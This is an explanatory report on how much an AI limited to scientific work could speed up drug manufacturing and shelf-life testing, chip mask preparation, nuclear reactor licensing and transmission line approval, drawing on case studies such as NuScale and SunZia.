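The chemists who discover a drug need only a few grams of it and can use an awkward method to make it. Before a factory can make it, other chemists look for a better synthesis route, the sequence of reactions that turns ingredients they can buy into the drug. Losses compound with each reaction. Ten reactions that each keep 80 per cent of the material leave 11 per cent, while six that each keep 90 per cent leave 53 per cent.

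Process modelling predicts how each reaction will behave in a larger vessel. A reactor the same shape as a flask but with 1,000 times the volume has only 100 times the surface area, so each litre has a tenth as much wall to lose heat through. A reaction that stays cool in the flask may overheat in the reactor and spoil the product, or explode. Engineers look for safe conditions by solving equations for heat, mixing and reaction rates. They also trace where each impurity forms and which later step removes it. A science-only AI could do all of this, though it would still need laboratory measurements for unknown values.

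Formulation means choosing the ingredients to combine with a drug and whether to deliver it as a tablet, capsule or liquid. Most of this is chemistry, but the designers also have to make assumptions about how large a tablet people will swallow and how long they will keep an opened bottle.

AI has already sped up some of the chemistry. In 2025, chemists at Roche and the Swiss university EPFL described Minerva, a program that chooses reaction conditions such as the catalyst and solvent. Laboratory robots run up to 96 reactions at once, and Minerva uses the results to choose the next set. In one case the chemists found better conditions for large-scale production in four weeks, whereas an earlier campaign had taken six months. The comparison was not controlled, and the later campaign may have benefited from what chemists learned in the earlier one. But Minerva uses a statistical model of reactions,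 not a language model, so the result applies almost unchanged to a science-only AI.

The company then makes qualification batches, traditionally three full-scale runs, to show that its equipment and staff can repeat the process. The company still has to make these batches, although good modelling makes a failed one less likely.

### How long a medicine has to age

Companies justify a medicine's expiry date by storing batches of it and testing them every few months. Most batches are kept in normal conditions, and some in warmer, damper ones that make the medicine degrade faster. FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), the American edition of an ICH draft, lists how much of this evidence a company should normally have when it applies to sell a product.

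| Product | Batches | Normal storage | Accelerated storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic drug | 3 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Generic copy of a synthetic drug | 3 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Biological product, such as an antibody | 3 | Usually the whole proposed shelf life, and at least 6 months | 6 months, but not as a basis for the shelf life |

If a synthetic drug barely changes in either kind of storage, the company can claim a longer shelf life than it has tested. For a drug kept at room temperature, the limit is twice the period tested in normal storage, and no more than 12 months beyond it. For a refrigerated drug, the limit is one and a half times that period, and no more than six months beyond it. Twelve months of data can therefore support a shelf life of 24 months at room temperature or 18 months in a refrigerator. If the drug deteriorates significantly in accelerated storage,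 the company can claim less extra time or none. In every case, it has to keep testing after approval.

These figures come from the draft. ICH adopted the final guideline in November 2026, and *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports several changes to the text. The revision was overdue, since it replaces six guidances that FDA published between 1996 and 2004 (Federal Register, 2025).

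### Using heat to predict a shelf life

Chemical reactions usually run faster when it is warmer, and the Arrhenius equation describes by how much:

ln k = ln A − Eₐ ÷ (R × T)

Here k is the rate at which an impurity forms, T is the temperature in kelvins and R is a constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. A reflects how often molecules collide in a way that lets them react. Eₐ, the activation energy, is the energy they need to react, and it determines how sensitive the reaction is to temperature. If chemists measure k at several high temperatures and plot ln k against 1 ÷ T, the points should fall on a straight line, which the chemists can extend to estimate k at the temperature of a refrigerator.

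Suppose a liquid medicine may contain no more than 0.2 per cent of a certain impurity. A laboratory heats samples for up to three weeks:

| Temperature | Time | Impurity formed | Rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 7 days | 0.44% | 0.063% |
| 50 °C | 14 days | 0.36% | 0.026% |
| 40 °C | 21 days | 0.21% | 0.010% |
| 5 °C (predicted) | 24 months | 0.15% | 0.00021% |

The slope of the line gives an activation energy of about 80 kilojoules per mole. The reaction should then be slower at 5 °C than at 40 °C by this factor:

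exp[(80,000 ÷ 8.314) × (1 ÷ 278.15 − 1 ÷ 313.15)] ≈ 48

At 40 °C the impurity reaches its limit in 20 days. At 5 °C it should take 48 times as long, or about 31 months, so three weeks of heating would support a two-year expiry date.

The predicted shelf life is very sensitive to the activation energy. Given the same rate at 40 °C, the medicine would last 19 months if the activation energy were 70 instead of 80, and 51 months if it were 90. The method also assumes that the same reaction dominates at every temperature, but at 60 °C a different reaction may take over, or an ingredient may melt.

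Three weeks of heating is worthwhile even if a science-only AI could instead calculate the activation energy from the structure of the molecules, because the calculation would leave a large uncertainty. Chemists regard an error of about 4 kilojoules per mole as very good for such a calculation. If no rate has been measured, an error of that size changes the predicted rate at 5 °C about sixfold, so the true figure could be five months or 16 years instead of 31 months.

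### Forecasts compared with real ageing

Pavčnik, Prunk and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Predictive Stability Testing*, checked such forecasts against two years of real storage. They work for Sandoz, a generic drug maker, or at the University of Ljubljana. They heated samples from one development batch of carfilzomib, a cancer drug given by infusion, to 40, 50 and 60 °C for up to 21 days and predicted what would form at 5 °C.

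| After 24 months at 5 °C | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Diol impurity | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Ethyl ether impurity | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| All impurities together | 0.88% | 1.06% |

The forecasts for the two individual impurities were very good. The forecast for total impurities was 17 per cent too low, within the 30 per cent margin the researchers had set. They also tried 12 other combinations of temperatures, and all of them underestimated the total at 24 months. Underestimating impurities makes a drug's shelf life look longer than it is, so a consistent error in this direction is more worrying than a random one of the same size.

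The forecasts were also less certain than they appear in the table. In the version that used all five temperatures, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the impurities crossed the permitted 0.2 per cent. Pavčnik and colleagues thought this mattered little during development, when a company is only choosing between recipes. It matters more at registration, because the usual method ends the shelf life when the confidence limit, rather than the average, crosses the permitted level.

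One of the 13 combinations used only 25 and 40 °C, roughly the temperatures companies already test for registration. It fitted the data perfectly because a straight line can always pass through two points, but it was the only combination to miss the 30 per cent margin.

Tablets and capsules are harder to predict because moisture affects them too. Chemists add a term to the equation, B × RH, where RH is the relative humidity and B is the drug's sensitivity to it. Modhave, Vrielynck and Roeleveld (2024), in *Assessing Drug Product Shelf Life Using the Accelerated Stability Assessment Program*, tested an experimental capsule this way for five weeks. At 60 °C, the main impurity reached 0.38 per cent in very dry air but only 0.12 per cent in very humid air. The drug was oxidising, and it oxidised faster when dry. They therefore left out the sachet of drying agent that companies often put in a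 bottle to protect its contents. (The probabilities they report for the two bottles point the other way, so they may have swapped them.)

Their check against real storage was weak because it gave them only one point to compare. At 25 °C they detected no impurity in the first six months and 0.07 per cent after 12, which agreed with the forecast. They had also tried two simpler equations, which fitted poorly, before choosing one that describes slow diffusion through a solid. Their estimate of the activation energy was uncertain by about 20 per cent. The shelf life is less uncertain than that figure implies, because errors in the slope and in A partly cancel out, but a regulator still has good reason to want more than one measurement from real storage.

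### When regulators accept a forecast

Under the draft guideline, a company can use a model to propose a longer shelf life than the standard limits allow, with no fixed cap on how far ahead the model can predict. The company should understand how the drug breaks down and show that the model works, for example by withholding the last measurement and checking whether the model predicts it. It should also consult regulators about what to submit. FDA expects to see new kinds of model, including machine learning, and would apply the same principles to them.

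But under the draft, models only supplement long-term storage tests. The company still has to age real batches for the whole proposed shelf life and reconsider the model if the batches deteriorate unexpectedly. The method suits biological drugs less well, because they often depend on the folded shape of a large molecule, which heat can destroy in ways that never happen in a refrigerator. For cell and gene therapies, the shelf life should generally be based on real-time data.

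With a good justification, a company can sometimes apply with less stability data. Chatterjee, Steiner and Kaul (2023), in *Industry Perspective*, cite an industry survey, covering five years, in which half of the drug programmes had less than 12 months of stability data at filing. They do not report how many of these applications succeeded. They want regulators to accept a short study, backed by data on similar molecules, while the company finishes the real-time tests. They argue that this could take years off development.

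Forecasting how a drug ages seems unlikely to save years for most drugs. The standard requirement is 12 months of ageing data, and the batches can usually age while patients go through a trial that lasts two years or more. Ageing is most likely to delay an application when the company changes its product late, because the batches need to have the same formulation and synthesis route as the product on sale. A new recipe near the end of the trials can mean that new batches have to age for 12 months. A forecast that regulators accepted could then save up to a year.

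Companies can benefit from forecasts earlier, without anyone's permission. *Drug Stability*, a 2022 review, reports that a predictive study takes three to four weeks, compared with at least six months for the standard tests. A chemist with five candidate recipes can discard the ones that spoil and start the long test with the best. Pavčnik and colleagues used their shortest test this way on three more versions of carfilzomib, which differed in their acids and acidity.

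### Checking a chip before anyone makes it

A chip starts as a layout, a set of drawings of the shapes in each layer of the circuit. The factory prints each layer onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by shining light through a patterned plate called a mask. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, so designers want to find mistakes before ordering one.

Design-rule checking is the first test. The factory supplies a list of geometric rules, such as the narrowest wire it can make and the smallest gap it can leave between two wires. If a gap is too narrow, the wires may touch and cause a short circuit. Software measures every shape in the layout and reports each violation. The check doesn't require predicting what people will do or taking new measurements of silicon.

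A layout can obey every rule and still print badly, because light blurs as it passes through the mask and the lens. The narrowest line that a machine can print in an evenly spaced pattern is roughly:

width = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁, which depends on the pattern and the process, cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. With light of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, the limit is about 36 nanometres. Near that limit, corners become round and lines shorten at their ends.

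Lithography simulation predicts this blurring. The software calculates the brightness I at each point on the wafer from the mask pattern M:

I = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ ∗ M|²

Each hᵢ is one way the light source and lens spread out a point of light, and ∗ means applying that spread to the whole mask. The weight wᵢ sets how much each result contributes to the total. The light-sensitive coating on the wafer reacts wherever the brightness passes a threshold, which gives the outline of the printed shape. The software compares this outline with the intended one, moves the edges of the shapes on the mask to compensate, and calculates again. It repeats this for billions of shapes, and for small errors in focus and exposure, until the outlines stay within tolerance.

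Designers also estimate what share of chips will work. If defects fall at random, that share is about e^(−A × D), where A is now the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 per cent of 1-square-centimetre chips will work, but only 55 per cent of 6-square-centimetre chips will. A design can therefore be too expensive to sell even if it prints perfectly.

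### What faster simulation saves

Nvidia, which makes processors for this kind of work, said in 2023 that its cuLitho software could run the mask calculations up to 40 times as fast, so a mask that had taken two weeks to prepare could be ready overnight. These are a vendor's figures, but the task suits parallel processors because they can work on many parts of the mask at once.

The time saved is a small share of the time it takes to get working chips. Suppose the calculations take two weeks, making the masks takes three, processing the wafers takes 14, and packaging and testing take four. Doing the calculations overnight saves 13 days out of 23 weeks, or about 8 per cent. The saving may be smaller, because the factory prints the layers in order and can start using the first masks while computers are still preparing the last ones.

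Better simulation could save more time by preventing a second attempt. If the first chips fail because a pattern printed badly, the company has to correct the layout, order at least some new masks and process more wafers, which could take months. But many chips fail because of errors in the circuit's logic, which design-rule checking and lithography simulation don't test for. A science-only AI could also check for those errors.

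Machine learning can also flag risky patterns while designers are still drawing the layout. A network trained on past simulation results quickly screens a new layout and sends suspicious pieces to the full simulation. As with toxicity predictors, the patterns it misses do little harm unless it replaces the full check.

A chip design can be checked almost entirely by computer because the factory has already done the physical work. Its engineers spent years printing and measuring test patterns to write the factory's rules and tune its simulation, which can be used for every later chip made by the same process. The factory also readily accepts the result because the check uses its own rules. Each new drug, however, breaks down in its own way, so its maker has to age new batches even if the factory has made a hundred other medicines. Chip designers lose their advantage when a factory introduces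 a new manufacturing process, because engineers then have to print and measure test wafers again.

### Suppliers and inspectors

Drug and chip companies still have to buy materials, reserve factory time and convince others that the factory is fit for the job.

| Step | Class | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Drug: synthesis route, process model and impurity control | Technical task | Experiments and computing |
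| Drug: formulation | Mixed task | Experiments, and assumptions about how patients use the medicine |
| Drug: qualification batches | Physical waiting | Running the plant |
| Drug: shelf-life tests | Physical waiting, followed by acceptance | Months of ageing |
| Chip: design-rule check and lithography simulation | Technical task | Computing |
| Chip: masks, wafers and packaging | Physical waiting | Hundreds of processing steps |
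| Both: size of the first order | Mixed task | A forecast of how many people will buy |
| Both: supplier contracts | Human-facing task | Negotiation and the supplier's spare capacity |
| Drug: factory inspection | Human-facing task | The inspectors' schedule and judgement |

A science-only AI could work out which suppliers' materials are pure enough and how much of each the factory needs. It could not judge whether a supplier will keep a promise, or persuade a busy chip factory to move a small customer up its queue. Changing suppliers can also create more technical work, because the new supplier's ingredient may contain new impurities that affect the drug's shelf life.

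Inspectors visit drug factories to check that staff follow the written process and keep honest records. The AI could help the company find gaps in its records beforehand, but inspectors would still have to make the visit. Regulators could avoid some visits by relying on one another's reports, but they have found this difficult. RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* shows that, for factories that make active ingredients, regulators readily share their inspection plans but have made only moderate progress in sharing inspection reports. Joint inspections fell by half from one reporting period to the next.

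## Producing the safety evidence for a reactor licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has to judge a reactor's safety before it is built, whereas inspectors can visit a drug factory before patients take anything it makes. Nobody will test the finished reactor by causing its worst accident, either. Applicants therefore rely mostly on calculations, and run experiments on fuel, valves and scale models to show that the calculations are right.

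A science-only AI could do many of these calculations. Whether that would bring a reactor into service sooner depends on how long the experiments take, how the NRC's reviewers respond and what the owner does once it has a licence.

### What an applicant has to show

A company can take two main routes to a licence. It can get a construction permit with a preliminary design, then apply separately for an operating licence before it loads any fuel. Alternatively, the NRC can certify a complete design, which any company can then cite when it applies for a combined licence to build and operate a plant.

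On either route, the NRC's staff must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. For a new kind of reactor, the applicant must also show that each safety feature works and that the features do not interfere with one another, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). The applicant can use analysis, tests or operating experience, but it needs enough real-world data to check its computer programs.

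| Evidence | What it covers | Class | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron and heat-flow simulation | Whether the chain reaction stays under control and the fuel stays cool | Technical task | Computing, and data to check the programs |
| Accident analysis | What happens if a pipe breaks or a pump stops | Technical task | Repeated runs after each design change |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | How often failures would combine to damage the core | Mixed task | Equipment records and estimates of operator error |
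| Materials data | How metal and fuel withstand heat and radiation | Physical waiting | Months or years in furnaces and test reactors |
| Siting | Earthquakes, floods, weather and nearby population | Technical task, with some physical waiting | Drilling, and a year or more of weather records |
| Emergency planning | How the authorities would protect people nearby | Mixed task, then human-facing | Assumptions about evacuation, and local agreement |

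In a reactor core, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Engineers track the ratio k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power is steady when k equals 1 and grows when k is above 1. Heat changes the density of the fuel and coolant, which changes k, so a simulation has to solve for neutrons and heat together, as numerical solvers already do.

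Stopping the chain reaction doesn't stop the heat, because the broken atoms keep decaying. A standard approximation is:

P ÷ P₀ ≈ 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

P₀ is the power before shutdown, T is how long the reactor had been running and t is the time since it stopped, with T and t in seconds. A reactor that has run for a year at 200 megawatts of heat still produces about 2.1 megawatts one hour after shutdown and 0.9 megawatts after one day. For accident analysis, engineers work through a list of failures, make pessimistic assumptions about each and calculate whether this heat can escape before the fuel gets too hot.

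Materials data take longer to obtain. Engineers can put metal samples in a test reactor with a more intense flow of neutrons than the real plant will have, which causes decades' worth of damage in a few years. But as with heating a medicine to predict its shelf life, speeding up the damage can change what kind of damage occurs. Researchers led by Idaho National Laboratory spent about 12 years getting one heat-resistant metal, Alloy 617, into the American construction code for high-temperature reactors.

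Emergency planners have to estimate how people would behave, including how quickly residents would leave and how many people outside the emergency zone would leave too. A safer design can make these estimates matter less. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) describes the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor whose fuel particles each have a coating that holds in radioactive material at very high temperatures. Its developer expects the emergency zone to extend 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for conventional plants, which would reduce its area to about 1/1,600 of theirs.

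### A small fault tree

A probabilistic risk assessment combines the chances of separate failures. Analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core if normal cooling fails. If both pumps fail, an operator has half an hour to open a valve that lets water in from a tank.

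| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| Normal cooling fails | 0.1 per year |
| One backup pump fails to start | 0.01 |
| A shared fault, such as the wrong oil, stops both pumps | 0.0005 |
| The operator does not open the valve in time | 0.02 |
| The valve sticks | 0.001 |

Where an accident needs several failures at once, analysts multiply the chances. Where any one failure is enough, they add them, which is accurate enough when the chances are small:

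- Both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0005 = 0.0006
- No water from the tank: 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021
- Core damage: 0.1 × 0.0006 × 0.021 ≈ 1.3 per million years of operation

The shared fault accounts for five-sixths of the double pump failures, although it is only a twentieth as likely as the failure of a given pump. A science-only AI could estimate both figures from maintenance records and the physics of pumps. It could not estimate the operator's 0.02 in the same way, and the result depends heavily on that number:

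| Assumption | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|
| Operator fails 1 time in 10 | 6.1 |
| Operator fails 1 time in 50 | 1.3 |
| Operator fails 1 time in 500 | 0.18 |
| Valve opens by itself | 0.06 |

The risk estimate changes more than thirtyfold between the least and the most reliable operator. Better physics would not narrow that range, so risk assessment is a mixed task, even though operator reliability is the only number in the tree that doesn't describe a machine.

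### Where the operator's 0.02 comes from

Serious accidents are too rare to supply these figures directly. Analysts use plant records, observations of crews in control-room simulators and expert judgement. A common method called SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, starts with a 0.01 chance that the operators misdiagnose the problem and a 0.001 chance that they then carry out the right action wrongly. The analyst multiplies these for conditions such as stress, complexity and poor training. High stress doubles both, and so does moderate complexity:

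0.01 × 2 × 2 + 0.001 × 2 × 2 = 0.044

Having barely enough time to diagnose a problem would multiply a crew's estimated probability of error by ten. The arithmetic is easy, but the analyst has to judge how stressed and how well trained a crew will be in a control room that may not exist yet. Researchers who compared such estimates with the performance of real crews in simulators found that analysts using the same method could reach quite different figures.

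SPAR-H is itself a crude model of human behaviour, so a science-only AI would have to take its output from human specialists. But the AI could make their job easier by calculating the highest operator failure rate the design can tolerate. If the designers can accept two cases of core damage per million years from this accident, the operator may fail up to 3.2 per cent of the time. The specialists then only have to judge whether real crews would fail less often than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

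Designers can also remove the operator's task. Many new reactors use passive safety features, which work by gravity or natural circulation without pumps or anyone to start them. In the example, a valve that opens by itself cuts the estimate to 0.06. But if technicians leave the tank's pipe shut off after one test in a thousand, the estimate doubles to 0.12. Operators can also interfere with a working system. At Three Mile Island in 1979, they misread the reactor's state and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically.

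NuScale is an American company that designs small reactors. Its first design cools the core by natural circulation and needs no safety-grade electrical power. The cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons, but boiling leaves the boron behind, so the steam condenses into water with little boron. If enough of that water reached the core, the chain reaction could restart. The NRC's reviewers had to consider whether this could happen even after the emergency cooling had worked as intended. An operator could in principle help to cause it by restoring the flow at the wrong moment. A passive design therefore removes many operator-error estimates, but analysts still have to check how people's actions could affect it.

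### NuScale's first review

NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing the information for its US design certification application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. The application ran to more than 12,000 pages. NuScale also submitted 14 reports on particular topics and made over 2 million pages of supporting material available for inspection.

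The company had been talking to the NRC for years before it applied. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, put this period at eight years and the NRC's fees for it at $12 million. The institute also complained that reviewers asked for more information than they needed (NEI 2018).

NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* gives the dates of the review itself:

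| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| January to March 2017 | Checking that the application was complete |
| March 2017 to April 2018 | Preliminary evaluation and most of the questions |
| April 2018 to July 2019 | Evaluation with some issues still open, and its review by an advisory committee |
| July to December 2019 | Closing the open issues |
| December 2019 to July 2020 | The committee's second review |
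| August 2020 | Final safety report |

The review took 41 months from formal acceptance, just within the planned 42. The engineering company AMS Corp reported that NRC staff spent more than 100,000 hours on the first phase. This is consistent with the fees, which NEI put at $29 million after 14 months. At the rate of roughly $270 an hour quoted in Atomic Insights' *NRC accepted NuScale's DCA. Will it complete its review on time?*, that pays for about 107,000 hours. NuScale expected a final bill of $55 million to $65 million, or about 200,000 to 240,000 hours. The applicant therefore did perhaps ten times as much work as the regulator, so most of the labour an AI could save is the applicant's.

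Much of the elapsed time went on work that NuScale had not finished when it applied. It had not completed the piping design, and did the calculations during the review. It also lacked test results for a new valve in the emergency cooling system. The tests later led to numerous design changes, and both NuScale and the NRC had to redo work. The NRC tracked 29 especially difficult issues, some of which arose from an incomplete design or missing evidence.

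Answering the NRC's questions also took time. The NRC proposed that NuScale answer each formal question within 30 days, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that limit only about 70 per cent of the time. Many of the late answers concerned the difficult issues. In May 2020, another design change pushed the committee's second review back by more than five weeks.

A science-only AI could have finished the piping calculations before NuScale applied, and it might have found the boron problem earlier. It could also have helped NuScale answer the NRC's questions faster. If NuScale had answered each round in ten days instead of 60, a question that took two rounds would have been settled 100 days sooner. The total time saved would have been much less than the sum of the savings on each question, because the NRC pursued many at once. But the AI could not have replaced the valve tests unless reviewers trusted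 its model of a valve that nobody had used before.

After approving the design, the NRC had to write the certification into its regulations, with a period for public comment, which took until January 2023. That November, NuScale and the Utah utilities that had planned to buy the first plant cancelled the project, after its expected costs had risen and too few customers had signed up.

### Licence documents written by AI

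Most of the recent claims about AI in licensing concern paperwork. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had converted a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. Gordian produced 208 pages in a day, which would typically take a team four to six weeks.

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the expert who checked the result described it as what one would expect of a first version. Experts had written the source documents and the detailed instructions that Gordian followed at each step. Gordian sometimes confused a safety limit with the range in which a plant normally operates, a serious mistake in a licence application. But it found gaps and inconsistencies in the source documents, which might save a round of questions later.

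Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, tested a Microsoft tool at Idaho National Laboratory. The tool drafted one chapter, a general description of a small gas-cooled reactor and its safety case. Safety analysts who read the draft estimated that the tool would halve the time needed to write the document, but nobody timed the work with and without it. The draft described boric acid controls and emergency cooling systems that the reactor did not have. It also gave the project's power as 600 megawatts, although the test facility was built for no more than 20. The tool used GPT-4o, which was already out of date, so these errors are a poor guide to what current models can do.

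Other figures are less well supported. Microsoft claims that its tool cut the permitting process by 92 per cent for Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer, and saves the developer $80 million a year. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes an Argonne National Laboratory system to handle questions between applicants and the NRC.

| Tool | Task | Saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
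| Gordian | Converting an existing safety analysis | One day instead of four to six weeks | One demonstration, compared with a typical time |
| Microsoft's tool, at Idaho | Drafting a descriptive chapter | About 50% of the time | Readers' estimate |
| Microsoft's tool, at Aalo | Permitting | 92% | The vendor's claim |
| Argonne's proposed system | Questions and answers | 65% of the time, up to 77% of the labour | Projection |

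The NRC uses AI too. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop in March 2026 that the agency was taking "small steps" because moving too fast could set it back (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*). By June, she was crediting AI with shorter reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The NRC also changed its procedures and management over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

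We can infer little about a science-only AI from these results, because the tools in the two demonstrations are language models and worked from evidence that engineers had already produced. Drafting a chapter in a day saves elapsed time only if the calculations and tests behind it are complete. Several teams can also write different chapters at once, so faster drafting may save less time overall. A science-only AI could do much of the new safety analysis, such as calculating how the reactor behaves in an accident that nobody has yet studied, or repeating hundreds of accident calculations overnight after an engineer moves a pipe. None of the four claimed savings measures the value of that work.

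### The 18-month deadline

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set fixed deadlines for its decisions. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* allows no more than 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order requires it to enforce the deadlines by capping those fees.

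The table combines the NRC's figures for earlier reviews with the results of two reviews it finished in autumn 2026. Clinch River is a plant that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility, plans to build. Long Mott is a project by the chemical company Dow to build four Xe-100 reactors in Texas.

| Review | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 1, a test reactor | 21 months | 18 months |
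| Hermes 2, based on Hermes 1 | 14 months | 10 months |
| NuScale's second design | 24 months | 22 months |
| Kemmerer 1, a sodium-cooled reactor | 27 months | 18 months |
| Clinch River | 18 months | 14 months |
| Long Mott | 18 months | 18 months |

These reviews were much shorter than NuScale's first, but the comparison overstates how much faster the NRC has become. All except the review of NuScale's second design were for construction permits, which require only a preliminary design, and each owner will need an operating licence later. The review times also leave out the period between the application and the formal start of the review. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that TVA applied in May 2025 and the review began in July, so TVA waited about 16 months in all. The NRC had also approved both Hermes reactors before Trump's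 order, so reviews were already getting faster.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes savings of up to eight months on construction permits to reviewing different parts of an application at once, managing the work better and changing how staff engage with the advisory committee. Reusing evidence also seems to help. Kairos Power's Hermes 2 closely follows Hermes 1, and its review took eight months less. NuScale's second design benefited too, since reviewers already knew most of its features from the first.

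The NRC has since extended both approaches. Under a rule it finalised in October 2026, companies can support their applications with data from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that they must still explain any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Another new rule is meant to shorten contested hearings, in which opponents of a project can challenge the application before judges. These often took years. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most should now finish in about a year, and they will start while the technical review is still under way. If they do, a hearing will often not delay a licence when the technical review takes 18 months.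 It could delay the licence again if an AI helped to cut that review to six months.

### Whether faster evidence would bring faster licences

Sinha Roy and colleagues describe safety documents as a critical constraint on new reactors, and many developers would agree. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* also complains about the demands of the regulator, the NRC. NuScale's first design is a smaller, simpler version of a type that the NRC has regulated for decades. Because even that was so hard to license, the institute argues, truly new designs will be harder. An AI that produced evidence cheaply would make heavy demands easier to meet, even if the NRC never relaxed them.

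The NRC's account of the NuScale review puts more weight on unfinished tests and late design changes. Each side has an interest in blaming the other, but the valve tests support the NRC's account because they showed that the design needed to change. Extra calculation before the application would have helped most where the physics was already well understood. For new fuels, coolants and alloys, the solver needs test data before anyone can rely on it.

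Reviewers also have to understand the evidence. A science-only AI could produce ten times as many accident calculations, but reviewers might need longer to decide which ones mattered. The NRC has been losing staff while its workload grows. FedScoop reported that when senators asked in 2026 whether the agency was managing the risks of faster reviews, its chairman, Ho Nieh, told them there would be "no rubber-stamping". Public trust affects the schedule through hearings and politics, and a serious accident at a quickly licensed reactor would probably slow every later application.

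Some of the time needed to license a reactor falls outside technical review. At Clinch River, NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in June 2026, the agency held a public hearing in August, and TVA received its permit at the end of September. At Long Mott, the permit came less than two weeks after the final safety report.

Neither owner has started building. TVA has announced no construction date and is still negotiating with its partners over who will pay for a first-of-a-kind plant. Construction can easily take longer than licensing. The two newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took just over ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. Smaller reactors should be quicker to build, though no American company has yet completed one of these new commercial designs.

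Dow has not finished its engineering, and its board has not approved Long Mott. The company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and, if it goes ahead, to start the reactors in the early 2030s. A six-month review would have given Dow its permit a year earlier, in late 2025. But the reactors would start no sooner unless the earlier permit had also brought forward the engineering and the investment decision.

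## Getting a transmission line approved

Unlike a reactor, a long power line crosses many people's land, and one gap in the route can stop the whole project. SunZia carries electricity 550 miles from wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona, where it joins other lines to the west. Its first plans date from 2006, according to Inside Climate News' *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Receives Final Federal Approval*. Construction began in September 2023 and full operation in June 2026, according to *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (2026), an announcement by the line's owner, Pattern Energy. Construction therefore took less than three of the project's 20 years.

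A science-only AI could calculate where a line should run and how it would affect wildlife. Whether this would get the line approved sooner depends on why people object to it.

### SunZia from first plans to operation

About 31 per cent of the route crosses land managed by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), a federal agency. Another 41 per cent is state land, and the rest is private or has other owners. SunZia needed a right-of-way (permission to use a strip of land) from BLM, approval from both states, and agreements with landowners. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before they decide on it. For a large project, the result is an environmental impact statement.

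Most of the dates below come from the Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision* (2023) and the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, an account by one of the line's main supporters. The dates of the state decisions come from *SunZia Status*, by the Cascabel Working Group, a local group that follows the project.

| Date | Event |
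|---|---|
| May 2009 | BLM starts the first environmental review |
| May 2011 | The Defense Department accepts BLM's preferred route if part of it moves north |
| May 2012 | The Defense Department withdraws its support |
| June 2013 | BLM publishes the first final statement |
| May 2014 | BLM and the Defense Department agree that SunZia will bury five miles of the line |
| December 2014 | Eleven parties sign an agreement on historic sites; the Tohono O'odham Nation declines |
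| January 2015 | BLM approves the route |
| February 2016 | Arizona approves the line |
| September 2016 | BLM grants the right-of-way |
| September 2018 | New Mexico's utility regulator dismisses SunZia's application |
| March 2020 | SunZia applies to BLM to change the route |
| June 2021 | BLM starts the second environmental review |
| February 2023 | BLM publishes the second final statement |
| May 2023 | BLM approves the new route |
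| September 2023 | Construction begins |
| June 2026 | The line is fully operational |

The longest dispute was with the military, which flies drones and missiles at very low altitude at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Some flights pass over land north of the range that the military can take over temporarily, and SunZia's first route crossed that land. The Obama administration chose SunZia in 2011 as one of seven lines for faster federal review, but seven months later the Defense Department objected that the line would interfere with missile tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the military, then looked for solutions, and the two sides agreed to bury part of the line. By late 2017 they were discussing the route again, because the military wanted to use the range to test newer technologies. SunZia eventually moved that part of the line out of the area.

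New Mexico's regulator dismissed the application because SunZia had not specified precisely enough where the line would run. SunZia could apply again with more detail, and both states later approved the new route.

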